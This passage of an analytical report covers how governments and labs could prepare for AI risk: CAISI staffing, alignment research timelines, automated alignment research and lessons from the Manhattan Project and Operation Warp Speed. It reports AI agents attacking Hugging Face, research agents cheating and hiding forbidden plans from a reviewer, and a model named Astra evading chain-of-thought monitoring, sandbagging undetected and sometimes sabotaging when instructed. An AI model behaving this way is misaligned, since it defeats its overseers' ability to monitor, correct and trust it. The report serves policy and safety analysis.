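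A government can spend years building expertise and get little from it if decision-makers do not ask for it. CAISI, for example, seems to have tested one of the two Anthropic models days before the June order that took them offline, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

The Institute for Progress recommends that CAISI have a budget of at least $84 million a year and at least 184 staff. That is about $457,000 per person, which also covers costs such as computing. At the same rate, CAISI's current $10 million budget would support about 22 people. The think tank considers CAISI's independence and access even more important than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet, and to place staff inside AI companies.

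Congress is considering smaller sums. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. FedScoop reported that at a hearing in July, the day after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Obernolte said the attack showed how urgent CAISI's work was. CAISI already existed and had support from both parties, but in November its budget was still $10 million.

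### Why expertise decays

Governments can also lose experts faster than they hire them. More than 300,000 federal workers left in 2025 as the Trump administration shrank the government, according to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). New recruits often leave too. In the 2023 fiscal year, 33,802 civil servants quit after less than a year in the job.

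The effect of turnover depends on how long it takes to hire and train replacements. Suppose 10 people leave a team of 100 each year, and each replacement takes 27 months to hire and fully train. At any time, about 23 of the 100 posts will be vacant or held by someone still in training (10 departures a year × 2.3 years). If the team can hire people who already know the work, and each replacement takes 101 days, the number falls to about three. Good pay and a good reputation therefore matter even after the team is complete, because they affect how many people leave and how much training their successors need.

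Skills also go out of date. The NRC's resident inspectors, who work full time at a particular power plant, take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. That schedule suits reactors because they change slowly, but AI companies can replace their best model within months. In 2023 much safety testing consisted of asking a chatbot dangerous questions and grading its answers. Testers now also have to give AI agents long tasks with real tools and watch for attempts to get around restrictions. Someone who learned the job in 2023 and then stopped learning would need retraining.

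This makes experts different from most other measures a government could prepare. A draft treaty stays usable for years with occasional updates, and a security feature in a chip can stay switched off until somebody needs it. Testers need new models to test and a salary every month, whether or not there has been a warning.

### Borrowing experts

A government that needed experts immediately could borrow them, most quickly from another agency, because its staff may already have clearances. When a vetted worker moves within the Department of War, officials accept the earlier vetting in about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Federal agencies can also borrow staff from universities and some non-profits for up to two years, which can be extended to four. But each loan leaves the lender with fewer staff, and after an AI-assisted cyberattack the agencies with the best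 specialists would need them too.

Kratsios wants experts from industry to serve "tours of duty" in government. OPM's Tech Force, announced in December 2025, similarly offers two-year posts to about 1,000 technologists at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Short tours work well for people who arrive with the right skills, but someone who had to train as long as an NRC inspector would leave at about the time they qualified.

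Agencies can also hire contractors, but this is not always faster or cheaper. A contractor without a clearance faces the 243-day wait. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, says contractors who work like full-time employees cost 25% to 100% more than federal staff, though he wants agencies to spend less on contractors and so has a reason to emphasise the cost. A firm that tests models for the government may also do paid work for the companies that make them, and it will not want to lose those customers.

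Outside auditors have the same problem in a stronger form if the company under review chooses and pays them, as the White House accord of September 2026 allows. In 2000, for example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. AI auditors have no such board, and setting one up would require experts in AI testing, who are already scarce.

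The most knowledgeable people work at the AI companies. Somebody on loan from OpenAI could judge an OpenAI model better than almost anyone in government, but would own shares that might fall if the judgment were unfavorable. US law generally bars officials from decisions that affect their finances, so a recruit would have to sell the shares, get a waiver or stay out of decisions about the companies whose products they know best. A recruit who hopes to return to the company has a similar conflict, which selling the shares does not remove.

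Past employment can cause trouble even without a financial interest. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. A rule against hiring anyone who had worked at a leading AI company would exclude many of the people best able to do the job, including some who helped to build the British institute quickly.

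The NRC handles the problem with rules instead of a ban. Its resident inspectors must disclose earlier relationships with a plant's staff, and the agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees. No inspector may stay at the same plant for more than seven years. CAISI would need similar rules if it placed staff inside AI companies, as the Institute for Progress proposes. The think tank also wants CAISI to help pay for some of the companies' safety and security work, which could make testers reluctant to report that the work had failed.

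## How long alignment research takes and how much of it can be hurried

A company can obey a regulator's order to make its models safe only if somebody has worked out how. Developers can already get chatbots to behave well most of the time. They are much less sure of AI agents that work alone for long periods, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. OpenAI admits in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that builds its own successors. Alignment research is meant to fill these gaps, but nobody knows how many steps remain.

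### Problems of unknown size

An engineer who has built forty bridges can roughly estimate the next one's cost and opening date. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts such work with problems that need solving only once, such as making fusion power profitable. Giving every child a laptop is hard, but planners can estimate its cost. For a one-off problem, experts may not know the cost even to within a factor of ten. Breaking the problem into parts helps less than one might hope, because nearly all the difficulty may lie in one part.

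Cotton-Barratt suggests a simple model for such cases. Someone picks the smallest amount of work that could plausibly solve the problem, x, and the largest, y, and treats every doubling in between as equally likely to bring success:

*chance of success after z years of work = log(z ÷ x) ÷ log(y ÷ x)*

In Cotton-Barratt's model, a problem that might need anything from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years has a one-in-three chance of being solved within 1,000, and each doubling of the total work adds about ten percentage points. The first doubling takes 100 researcher-years and the last takes 50,000, so a year of work adds far more to the chance of success while few people are working on the problem. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the model is crude. It also assumes that people will recognise a solution when they have one, which is doubtful for alignment because a model that has only learned to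 pass the tests could look aligned.

### Dividing the work

The total amount of work doesn't settle how long it takes, because some of it can be shared out and some cannot. Let s be the years of serial work, p the years that the rest would take a single team, and n the number of teams. Then the time to finish, T, is

*T = s + p ÷ n*

With s = 3 and p = 12, four teams need 6 years and twelve teams need 4. No number of teams could finish in less than 3 years. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program.

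The table compares that case with two others in which the total work is the same but the serial part is smaller or larger.

| Teams | s = 1, p = 14 | s = 3, p = 12 | s = 8, p = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years | 15 years | 15 years |
| 4 | 4.5 years | 6 years | 9.8 years |
| 12 | 2.2 years | 4 years | 8.6 years |
| 100 | 1.1 years | 3.1 years | 8.1 years |

A single team takes 15 years in every column, so people watching a small field cannot tell which column applies until more money arrives and they see how much the work speeds up. The formula also overstates how much large efforts speed up research, since it assumes that teams never duplicate or delay one another's work. Governments that hurried research, as in the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed, raised n by paying for several approaches at once.

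### The argument for a large serial part

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment for more than two decades. In 2022 he argued that some alignment research takes a long time however many people work on it. In his invented example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 belong to four lines of work that each take 25 years regardless of how many people join, so the whole job takes 25 years even if all four run at once. If dangerous AI were 26 years away, anything that brought it two years closer would be fatal, even if researchers got all of the divisible work done in exchange.

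Soares thinks that many people can study the behaviour of existing models at the same time, but that the work of finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is hard to split up. Albert Einstein, for example, needed eight years to get from his first idea about gravity and acceleration, in 1907, to the finished theory of general relativity. Soares also thinks that fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas but less attached to them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts that five years will be enough, whatever the budget.

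This is a reply to people who would rather wait because they expect that once a dangerous system exists, the best scientists will turn to alignment and money will follow. Soares doubts even this, but his main point is that the newcomers would add researchers without reducing the share of the work that has to be done in sequence. He expects a handful of years, at best, between the first rudimentary dangerous systems and disaster.

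Critics raise three objections. Engineering has often moved much faster in wartime. Theorists tend to go wrong without experiments, so early conceptual work may be wasted. And alignment may not need a complete theory if researchers can find methods good enough for one generation of AI, which could then help with the next. Soares's side has an answer to the first objection. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, described research in 2013 as moving from philosophy to mathematics to engineering, and large numbers of people are most useful in the last stage. The third objection is harder to dismiss, because working one generation at a time would turn one long serial problem into several shorter ones. Whether that approach works depends on each generation arriving slowly enough for the methods to catch up.

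### Work for early and work for late

The best argument for leaving some research until later is in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. People see distant dangers poorly, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that developers have moved on to another kind, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades ahead would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

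Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Changing a field's direction helps more the sooner it happens, and training people or improving organisations early brings benefits for longer. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Ord also includes serial depth, his term for research that has to go through many stages in order, but he is least sure about it. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25, and neither figure comes from alignment research.

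Ord advised spending the early years mostly on recruiting, skills and flexible resources such as money and influence, and leaving most specialist research until later. He allowed exceptions, for example when early research shows whether a risk is real or helps a new field gain academic respect. At the time, a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, about 25 years away. By Ord's reasoning, anyone who now expects less time should do more of the specialist research today. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can predict the date precisely and considers how people should divide their efforts given that uncertainty.

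Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to start specialist work sooner. Many people will have a chance to work on a danger that arrives in fifty years. If it arrives early, only the people already working can help, and each of them matters more. He compared an extra unit of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with one aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that, by multiplying three ratios:

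- **Likelihood.** How probable early AI is compared with late AI. The median guess among his colleagues was 0.22.
- **Aim.** How useful today's research would be in the early case compared with the late one. The median was 1.5, because the near future is easier to see.
- **Crowding.** How much more work people will do in total if AI comes late. The median was 10.

The product is 3.3, so work on the early case came out about three times as valuable as work on the late case, even though the early case seemed much less likely. The guesses came from between five and eight people, and the product ranges from 0.12 with the lowest guesses to 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work done today attracts more work tomorrow. In that model, work on the late case came out about one and a half times as valuable. He tentatively concluded that the early case deserved more attention.

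He also noticed a social reason for neglecting it. Someone who prepares for an early danger that doesn't come will look foolish, even if the preparation was sensible, and few people want to risk twenty years of their career on that.

### From simulated robots to chatbots

One widely used alignment method gives a sense of how long it can take to put an idea into use. In June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on human preferences. People watch two short clips of a system's behaviour and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system learns to behave in ways the second model predicts people will prefer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices.

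| Date | What the method could do | Months since June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | train simulated robots and game players | 0 |
| September 2019 | adjust the style of text from a small language model | 27 |
| September 2020 | improve summaries of online posts and news | 39 |
| January 2022 | make OpenAI's commercial models follow instructions | 55 |
| November 2022 | train ChatGPT | 65 |

Nearly five and a half years passed between the first paper and ChatGPT, but not all of that time went to alignment work that had to be done in sequence. Good language models did not exist in 2017, and the method had to wait for them. Few people worked on it in the early years, so a larger effort might have gone faster, although the steps did build on one another. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to finish, since customers prefer a model that does what they ask. Research without that incentive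 may take longer.

Models trained on human preferences tend to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2026 researchers were still looking for better ways to prevent it, so the lead time for a fix, as defined here, had not ended.

Later methods can be quicker to develop because the tools already exist. In December 2022 Anthropic described how a model could criticise and revise its own answers using a list of written principles. Three months later it released Claude, a chatbot trained partly in this way. Development took longer than those three months, because Anthropic had been working on the method before publishing it.

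### The four-year project that lasted ten months

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a project to solve within four years the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. It promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, led the team.

Both resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, so nobody learned whether four years would have been enough. Leike said afterwards that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. The project lost institutional support long before the four years were up, which is a danger for any research programme that takes years and doesn't earn money. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue the work, but a team that breaks up loses time even if its ideas survive.

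The team did finish some research. In December 2023 it published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger student, a problem people will face if AI becomes smarter than they are. It used a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, to train GPT-4. With some adjustments to the training, the student performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, much better than its teacher but below GPT-4's full ability.

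For the rest of the plan, the team meant to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run many copies of it. The copies would raise n in the formula almost without limit.

### Can AI do the research?

People who favour waiting can reasonably argue that much of the missing research will soon be cheap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports that AI agents did better than human researchers on a question the Superalignment team had studied, how to train a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again.

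A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, worked within an Anthropic fellowship programme and gave agents ten known problems. The target models:

- agreed with users' mistaken beliefs
- gave in to tricks for extracting harmful answers
- obeyed instructions hidden in documents
- sought power
- deceived people
- made unsupported claims
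- showed social bias
- leaked private information
- exploited loopholes in their goals
- hid their uncertainty

For each problem, agents first surveyed the published research. Then five copies of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude read the code to catch shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained a small public model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five safety tests. The program also checked that the model had not become much worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could read one another's results and build on them.

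The agents reduced all ten problems. For each one, the best method also helped on a safety test the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents running for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the training chips.

The agents were compared with 28 researchers who each had at least a year in technical AI safety and had published on one of the problems. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic.

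Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The agents could see how their ideas performed and revise them, but the human researchers could not. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it is more likely to be inflated by luck. A fairer conclusion is that agents can try far more ideas than people can. Starting the agents from a human idea did not clearly improve their results, so human guidance may already add little on problems like these.

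Capability fell slightly, with instruction-following scores dropping on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on half of them. The study's check would not detect a drop of less than about 11 points. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents reran the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance, but some tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

Chen and colleagues also tested a model's ability to help align a stronger successor, which is closer to the situation that worries people. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit. The released version, after all of Anthropic's usual alignment training, scored 72%.

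These results cover only problems that already had a test. Agents can improve a score for sycophancy because people spent years defining sycophancy and writing questions that reveal it. A new kind of failure would have no such test, so agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research in which people cannot easily check the answer, which includes most of the work that Soares calls serial. The study therefore supports writing tests and looking for unknown failures early, and leaving the search for fixes until later, because agents may need only days to find a fix once a good test exists.

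### Why more researchers may not be enough

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The Information had reported a year earlier that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted this for September 2026 and a more advanced automated researcher for March 2028. By OpenAI's own measurements, it met the first date. If it also meets the second, it will have an automated researcher eight months after the deadline its Superalignment team had set for solving the whole alignment problem. The team had planned to build an automated researcher first.

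Agents in OpenAI's research organisation still need supervision. In August, they did about three workdays of effort for every human workday. But according to OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* why a huge increase in researchers may bring a smaller increase in progress. He gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. AI research is similar, since parts of an experiment must wait for earlier parts to finish. Large teams must also avoid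 duplicating work. Copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, so a hundred copies contribute less than a hundred different people would.

These limits could loosen. Agents can share notes and code much more easily than people can, so Trammell expects a large one-off gain in how many can work together usefully. Faster chips would shorten the experiments, and a smarter system might need fewer of them. Such improvements would reduce s in the formula, which extra human staff cannot do. Nobody has measured how large the reduction would be. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

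His argument applies to research on AI capabilities as much as to safety research. If the limits are severe, they slow alignment research, but they also slow the growth of dangerous capabilities, which lengthens the warning interval.

### The same tools speed up the danger

Companies can use automated research to make AI more capable as well as safer. Suppose that, at the human pace, alignment needs six more years of research and a dangerous capability needs five. If automation makes both ten times as fast, alignment takes about seven months and the capability takes six, so alignment is about five weeks late instead of a year. A five-week pause might then be enough, though that would be more than twice as long as the two weeks for which OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models in summer 2026.

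If alignment research speeds up only threefold while capabilities research speeds up tenfold, alignment takes two years and the capability still takes six months, so the gap grows to a year and a half. Chen and colleagues think an imbalance like this is a real possibility. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour. More serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see one. It is easier to tell whether a model has become more capable. OpenAI likewise writes that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

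A company could correct the imbalance by giving safety research more of its agents and chips. OpenAI's records from August suggest that this won't happen automatically. On 7 August it restricted Astra, its most capable model at the time, to more secure research environments. Over the following week, its reinforcement learning work used 59% less computing power on Astra-class models. Researchers moved to other models, and the increase there offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that talks about slowing AI should also cover what happens to the computing power that new rules free up.

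### Methods that stop working

Even a finished method may not last. AI companies rely heavily on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps it writes in ordinary language before it answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works this way, in September 2024. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators used these written steps to reconstruct what had happened.

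In mid-2025 Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reported. In September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that monitoring had become harder. Astra was better than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid secret messages in innocent-looking text.

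In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra seems to have been better behaved but also harder to monitor, which makes the better behaviour harder to confirm. OpenAI concluded that researchers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

Commercial pressure may make the problem worse. Ordinary models turn every round of reasoning into text, but Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that part of Astra can repeat a calculation several times without producing any text. Studies have found that models built this way can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed readable, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated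 to the design. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

Auditing methods can also fall behind in less visible ways. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that its pre-release tests had given no sign of such severe misbehaviour. It has since added tests for that behaviour, which will help if the next model misbehaves in a similar way.

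Alignment research goes out of date, which supports Ord's point about nearsightedness. A monitoring tool that researchers perfected for the models of 2024 would have needed rebuilding within two years, so governments cannot pay for the research once and store it until a warning comes. Trained people, a record of past failures and the habit of testing every new model keep their value for longer. Design decisions also need early attention, because a company that has built a product around unreadable reasoning will find it expensive to go back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, urged Pachocki to lead the writing of an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning, which he said would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

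## How far money and urgency shorten the work: the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed

Two strong examples support the view that a government could wait for a warning and then catch up. In the Second World War, the Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb less than three years after the US Army took charge of the work. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's Covid-19 vaccine programme, began in May 2020, and hospitals were giving the first authorised doses by mid-December. Perhaps money and urgency could also produce chip meters or alignment methods at short notice.

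Both programmes, however, started with a great deal of finished work, some of it decades old. Their value as evidence depends on how much of their speed came from money and urgency rather than from that earlier work.

### From fission to the first bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that its atoms had broken into two roughly equal parts. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that this process, which Frisch named fission, released a huge amount of energy. It also released neutrons that could split more atoms in a chain reaction.

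The US government spent very little on the discovery at first. The first federal money was $6,000, in February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling 2010). A month later Frisch and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, calculated in England that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Many physicists had assumed it would take tons. Their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, which reported in July 1941 that ten kilograms would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years.

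| Event | Date | Months after the discovery of fission |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn and Strassmann split uranium | December 1938 | 0 |
| Frisch–Peierls memorandum | March 1940 | 15 |
| MAUD report | July 1941 | 31 |
| President Roosevelt approves work towards a bomb | January 1942 | 37 |
| The Army takes over and appoints General Leslie Groves | August–September 1942 | 44–45 |
| First reactor runs in Chicago; Roosevelt approves the factories | December 1942 | 48 |
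| Trinity, the first test of a bomb | July 1945 | 79 |

The lead time was 42 months from Roosevelt's approval in January 1942, or about 31 months from his decision to build the factories. The three years before his approval were taken up partly by basic physics and partly by slow decisions. In August 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant, visiting from Britain, discovered that the head of the American uranium committee had locked the MAUD papers in a safe without showing them to the committee's members.

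An American review in May 1941 concluded that a bomb was certainly not possible before 1945. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, found the report disappointing, but it was right. MAUD's estimate of two years was half the actual time, even though the project later got almost all the money its leaders asked for.

### What the Manhattan Project started with

Two of the main routes to a bomb came from the cyclotron, a basic research machine that uses magnets to accelerate atomic particles. Ernest Lawrence had been building cyclotrons at Berkeley since 1930. In 1941 Glenn Seaborg's group used one to identify plutonium, an artificial element that splits even more readily than uranium-235. Lawrence then converted a smaller cyclotron into a prototype for separating uranium.

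The United States also had a strong community of experimental physicists by the 1930s, and refugees such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe had joined it. The project's managers could use money to move these physicists but not to train more in time. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, spent the first three months of 1943 travelling the country to recruit scientists, many of whom already had other war work. When the laboratory ran short of physicists in 1944, managers transferred some from Chicago and Oak Ridge, two of the project's other sites.

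Industry supplied much of the rest. Groves persuaded the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plutonium plants for its costs plus one dollar. DuPont already had managers and engineers who knew how to turn a laboratory process into a large, dangerous factory. The reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, took their electricity from the Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams. Work on Grand Coulee had begun in 1933, and it first produced power in 1941. A Belgian mining company had already shipped 1,200 tons of high-grade uranium ore to Staten Island in 1940.

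The war gave Groves powers that he could hardly have had in peacetime. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent the project almost 15,000 tons of silver to wind its magnets. Gosling notes that secrecy let managers make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Such powers are an argument for acting after a warning, since governments rarely grant them before one. But they were useful because the silver and the dam that the project drew on already existed.

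### Several routes at once

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot sustain the explosive reaction a bomb needs. The two forms behave the same way chemically and differ in mass by little more than 1%, so separating them is extremely hard. A single laboratory separator of the 1940 type would have needed 27,000 years to produce one gram of uranium-235. Engineers considered four methods:

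- **Electromagnetic separation** sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
- **Gaseous diffusion** pushes uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily.
- **The centrifuge** spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall.
- **Thermal diffusion** puts liquid uranium hexafluoride between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter form drifts towards the hot wall.

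Plutonium was another option for bomb material. A reactor can make it from the common uranium-238, and chemists can then separate it from the uranium because it is a different element.

In May 1942 the committee in charge could not tell which approach was best, so it recommended pushing four of them, including the reactor, towards full production at the same time. Groves told the reactor designers that a wrong decision was better than none and that time mattered more than money.

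The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge in November 1942 because the test machines kept breaking. Decades later, better centrifuges became the standard way to enrich uranium, so the project had given up the best long-term method for ones it could get working sooner. The government's uranium committee had dismissed thermal diffusion in 1940, but the Navy kept paying for research on it. In 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it, and Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant 20 times the size of the Navy's.

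None of the three remaining methods could supply enough highly enriched uranium alone, so engineers eventually fed the slightly enriched output of one plant into the next, with the electromagnetic plant doing the final stage. Having several approaches gave the project both backups and methods it could combine.

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and because of turnover, roughly half a million probably worked on it in all. It cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a Congressional Research Service report. More than 90% of the money went to factories and bomb materials, and the rest to developing and producing the weapons.

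### The pilot plants

Manufacturers normally build a small trial version of a new plant before the full one. Groves skipped that stage for the two biggest uranium plants. When the electromagnetic plant started up in late 1943, its vacuum tanks leaked, its welds failed and its magnets shorted out. Groves shut down the first section in December and sent the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The first four sections did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A trial plant might well have taken longer than four months, so skipping it probably saved time.

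The project did build a trial plant for plutonium. DuPont wanted a small reactor at Oak Ridge before the large ones at Hanford, although Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago scientists, saw no need for it. The small reactor started in November 1943 and was sending samples to Los Alamos by the following spring. Tests on them confirmed that reactor-made plutonium contained an impurity that would set off the planned bomb too early, because its gun-like design fired one piece of plutonium into another too slowly. Los Alamos abandoned that design on 17 July 1944. The first plutonium from Hanford arrived on 2 February 1945, so without the trial reactor the designers might have learned of the problem 200 days later.

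DuPont's caution helped again in September 1944, when the first Hanford reactor lost power a few hours after starting because xenon, a by-product of fission, was absorbing neutrons. DuPont's engineers had not foreseen this, but they had included many spare fuel tubes as a margin for problems of this general kind. Some scientists had complained that the spare tubes were excessive, but the engineers could use them to load more uranium and overcome the xenon. A rushed AI project could leave a similar margin, such as room in a data centre for monitoring equipment that nobody has designed yet.

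### The groundwork for the Covid-19 vaccines

On 10 January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. The first volunteer received Moderna's experimental vaccine on 16 March, 66 days later. Operation Warp Speed did not start until 15 May, so it had no part in designing that vaccine.

Moderna's vaccine and the one from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech use *messenger RNA* (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The vaccine gives human cells instructions for making the virus's *spike*, the protein it uses to enter cells, and the immune system learns to recognise it. At least four earlier pieces of work made this possible:

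1. **Modified mRNA.** Ordinary synthetic mRNA tends to provoke a strong inflammatory reaction. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed that chemically altering one of its building blocks greatly reduces the reaction.
2. **Lipid nanoparticles.** The body quickly destroys bare mRNA, so manufacturers wrap it in tiny balls of fat. Researchers had worked on such particles for decades, and in 2018 the FDA approved the first drug that used them.
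3. **A stable spike.** The spike changes shape when it enters a cell, and antibodies against the earlier shape work better. Researchers mapped the spike of a common-cold coronavirus in 2016. In 2017 a team that included scientists from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published a way to lock the spike of MERS, a deadlier coronavirus, in its earlier shape by changing two of its building blocks. Moderna and Pfizer used the same two changes in 2020.
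4. **Trial networks.** In July 2020 NIH combined four existing clinical trial networks, including one built to test HIV vaccines, to recruit volunteers for Covid-19 trials.

Moderna and NIH had planned a practice run for 2020 to see how fast they could make a vaccine against Nipah virus. When the pandemic came, they used the plan to make a COVID-19 vaccine instead.

The German company CureVac's vaccine is a rough test of how much the first item mattered. It also used mRNA, fat particles and the stabilised spike, and it had generous government funding, but its mRNA lacked the chemical change. In 2021 CureVac reported that the vaccine prevented fewer than half of Covid-19 cases, compared with about 95% for the other two. CureVac also gave a lower dose and tested against newer variants, so the missing change may explain only part of the gap.

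### What Warp Speed hurried

Companies usually develop vaccines one step at a time because each step can fail. They test a vaccine on animals, then on a few people, then on thousands, and build large factories only if the results look good. Overlapping these steps saves time but puts more money at risk.

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies shortened vaccine development in 2020 by combining trial phases or running them at the same time. Some also did certain animal studies alongside the human trials. Companies began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, with the government carrying much of the risk. GAO found that officials signed the production contracts for the six supported vaccines between July and November 2020, before the FDA had authorised any of them. The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of the year.

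Warp Speed also backed several technologies, much as Groves had. Two of the six vaccines used mRNA, two used a harmless virus as a carrier, and two contained the protein itself. Suppose each vaccine had a one-in-three chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is

*1 − (2/3)^6 ≈ 91%*

Trying the vaccines one after another would give the same 91% chance of success but could take six times as long, so funding them in parallel mainly saved time.

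Some steps had a minimum length. People in Pfizer's main trial needed two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety monitoring after the second dose for at least half of them. Those steps would take about 81 days even if everyone enrolled on the first day. The FDA then took three weeks to review the data. So steps that had to happen one after another took up about 102 of the 137 days between the start of the trial, on 27 July, and the vaccine's authorisation, on 11 December. Researchers also had to wait until enough volunteers had caught Covid-19 to compare the groups, and the autumn wave of infections shortened that wait.

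Comparing the two leading companies suggests that these minimums set the date of authorisation. Moderna's development and trials relied heavily on US government money. Pfizer turned down American development money and risked its own, though it had a US contract to buy 100 million doses if the vaccine succeeded. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine first and Moderna's a week later. Both companies had enough money to overlap the steps, but extra money could not shorten the two-month minimum.

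Money did matter for production, but only up to a point. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released 63.7 million, according to GAO. Supplies that had shipped within a week now took 4 to 12 weeks, because manufacturers around the world wanted the same things. The government gave 18 supply contracts legal priority over other orders and sped up visas for engineers who could install foreign equipment. It also arranged for 16 military staff to work in quality control at two factories until the factories could hire their own.

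### The two promises of April 1984

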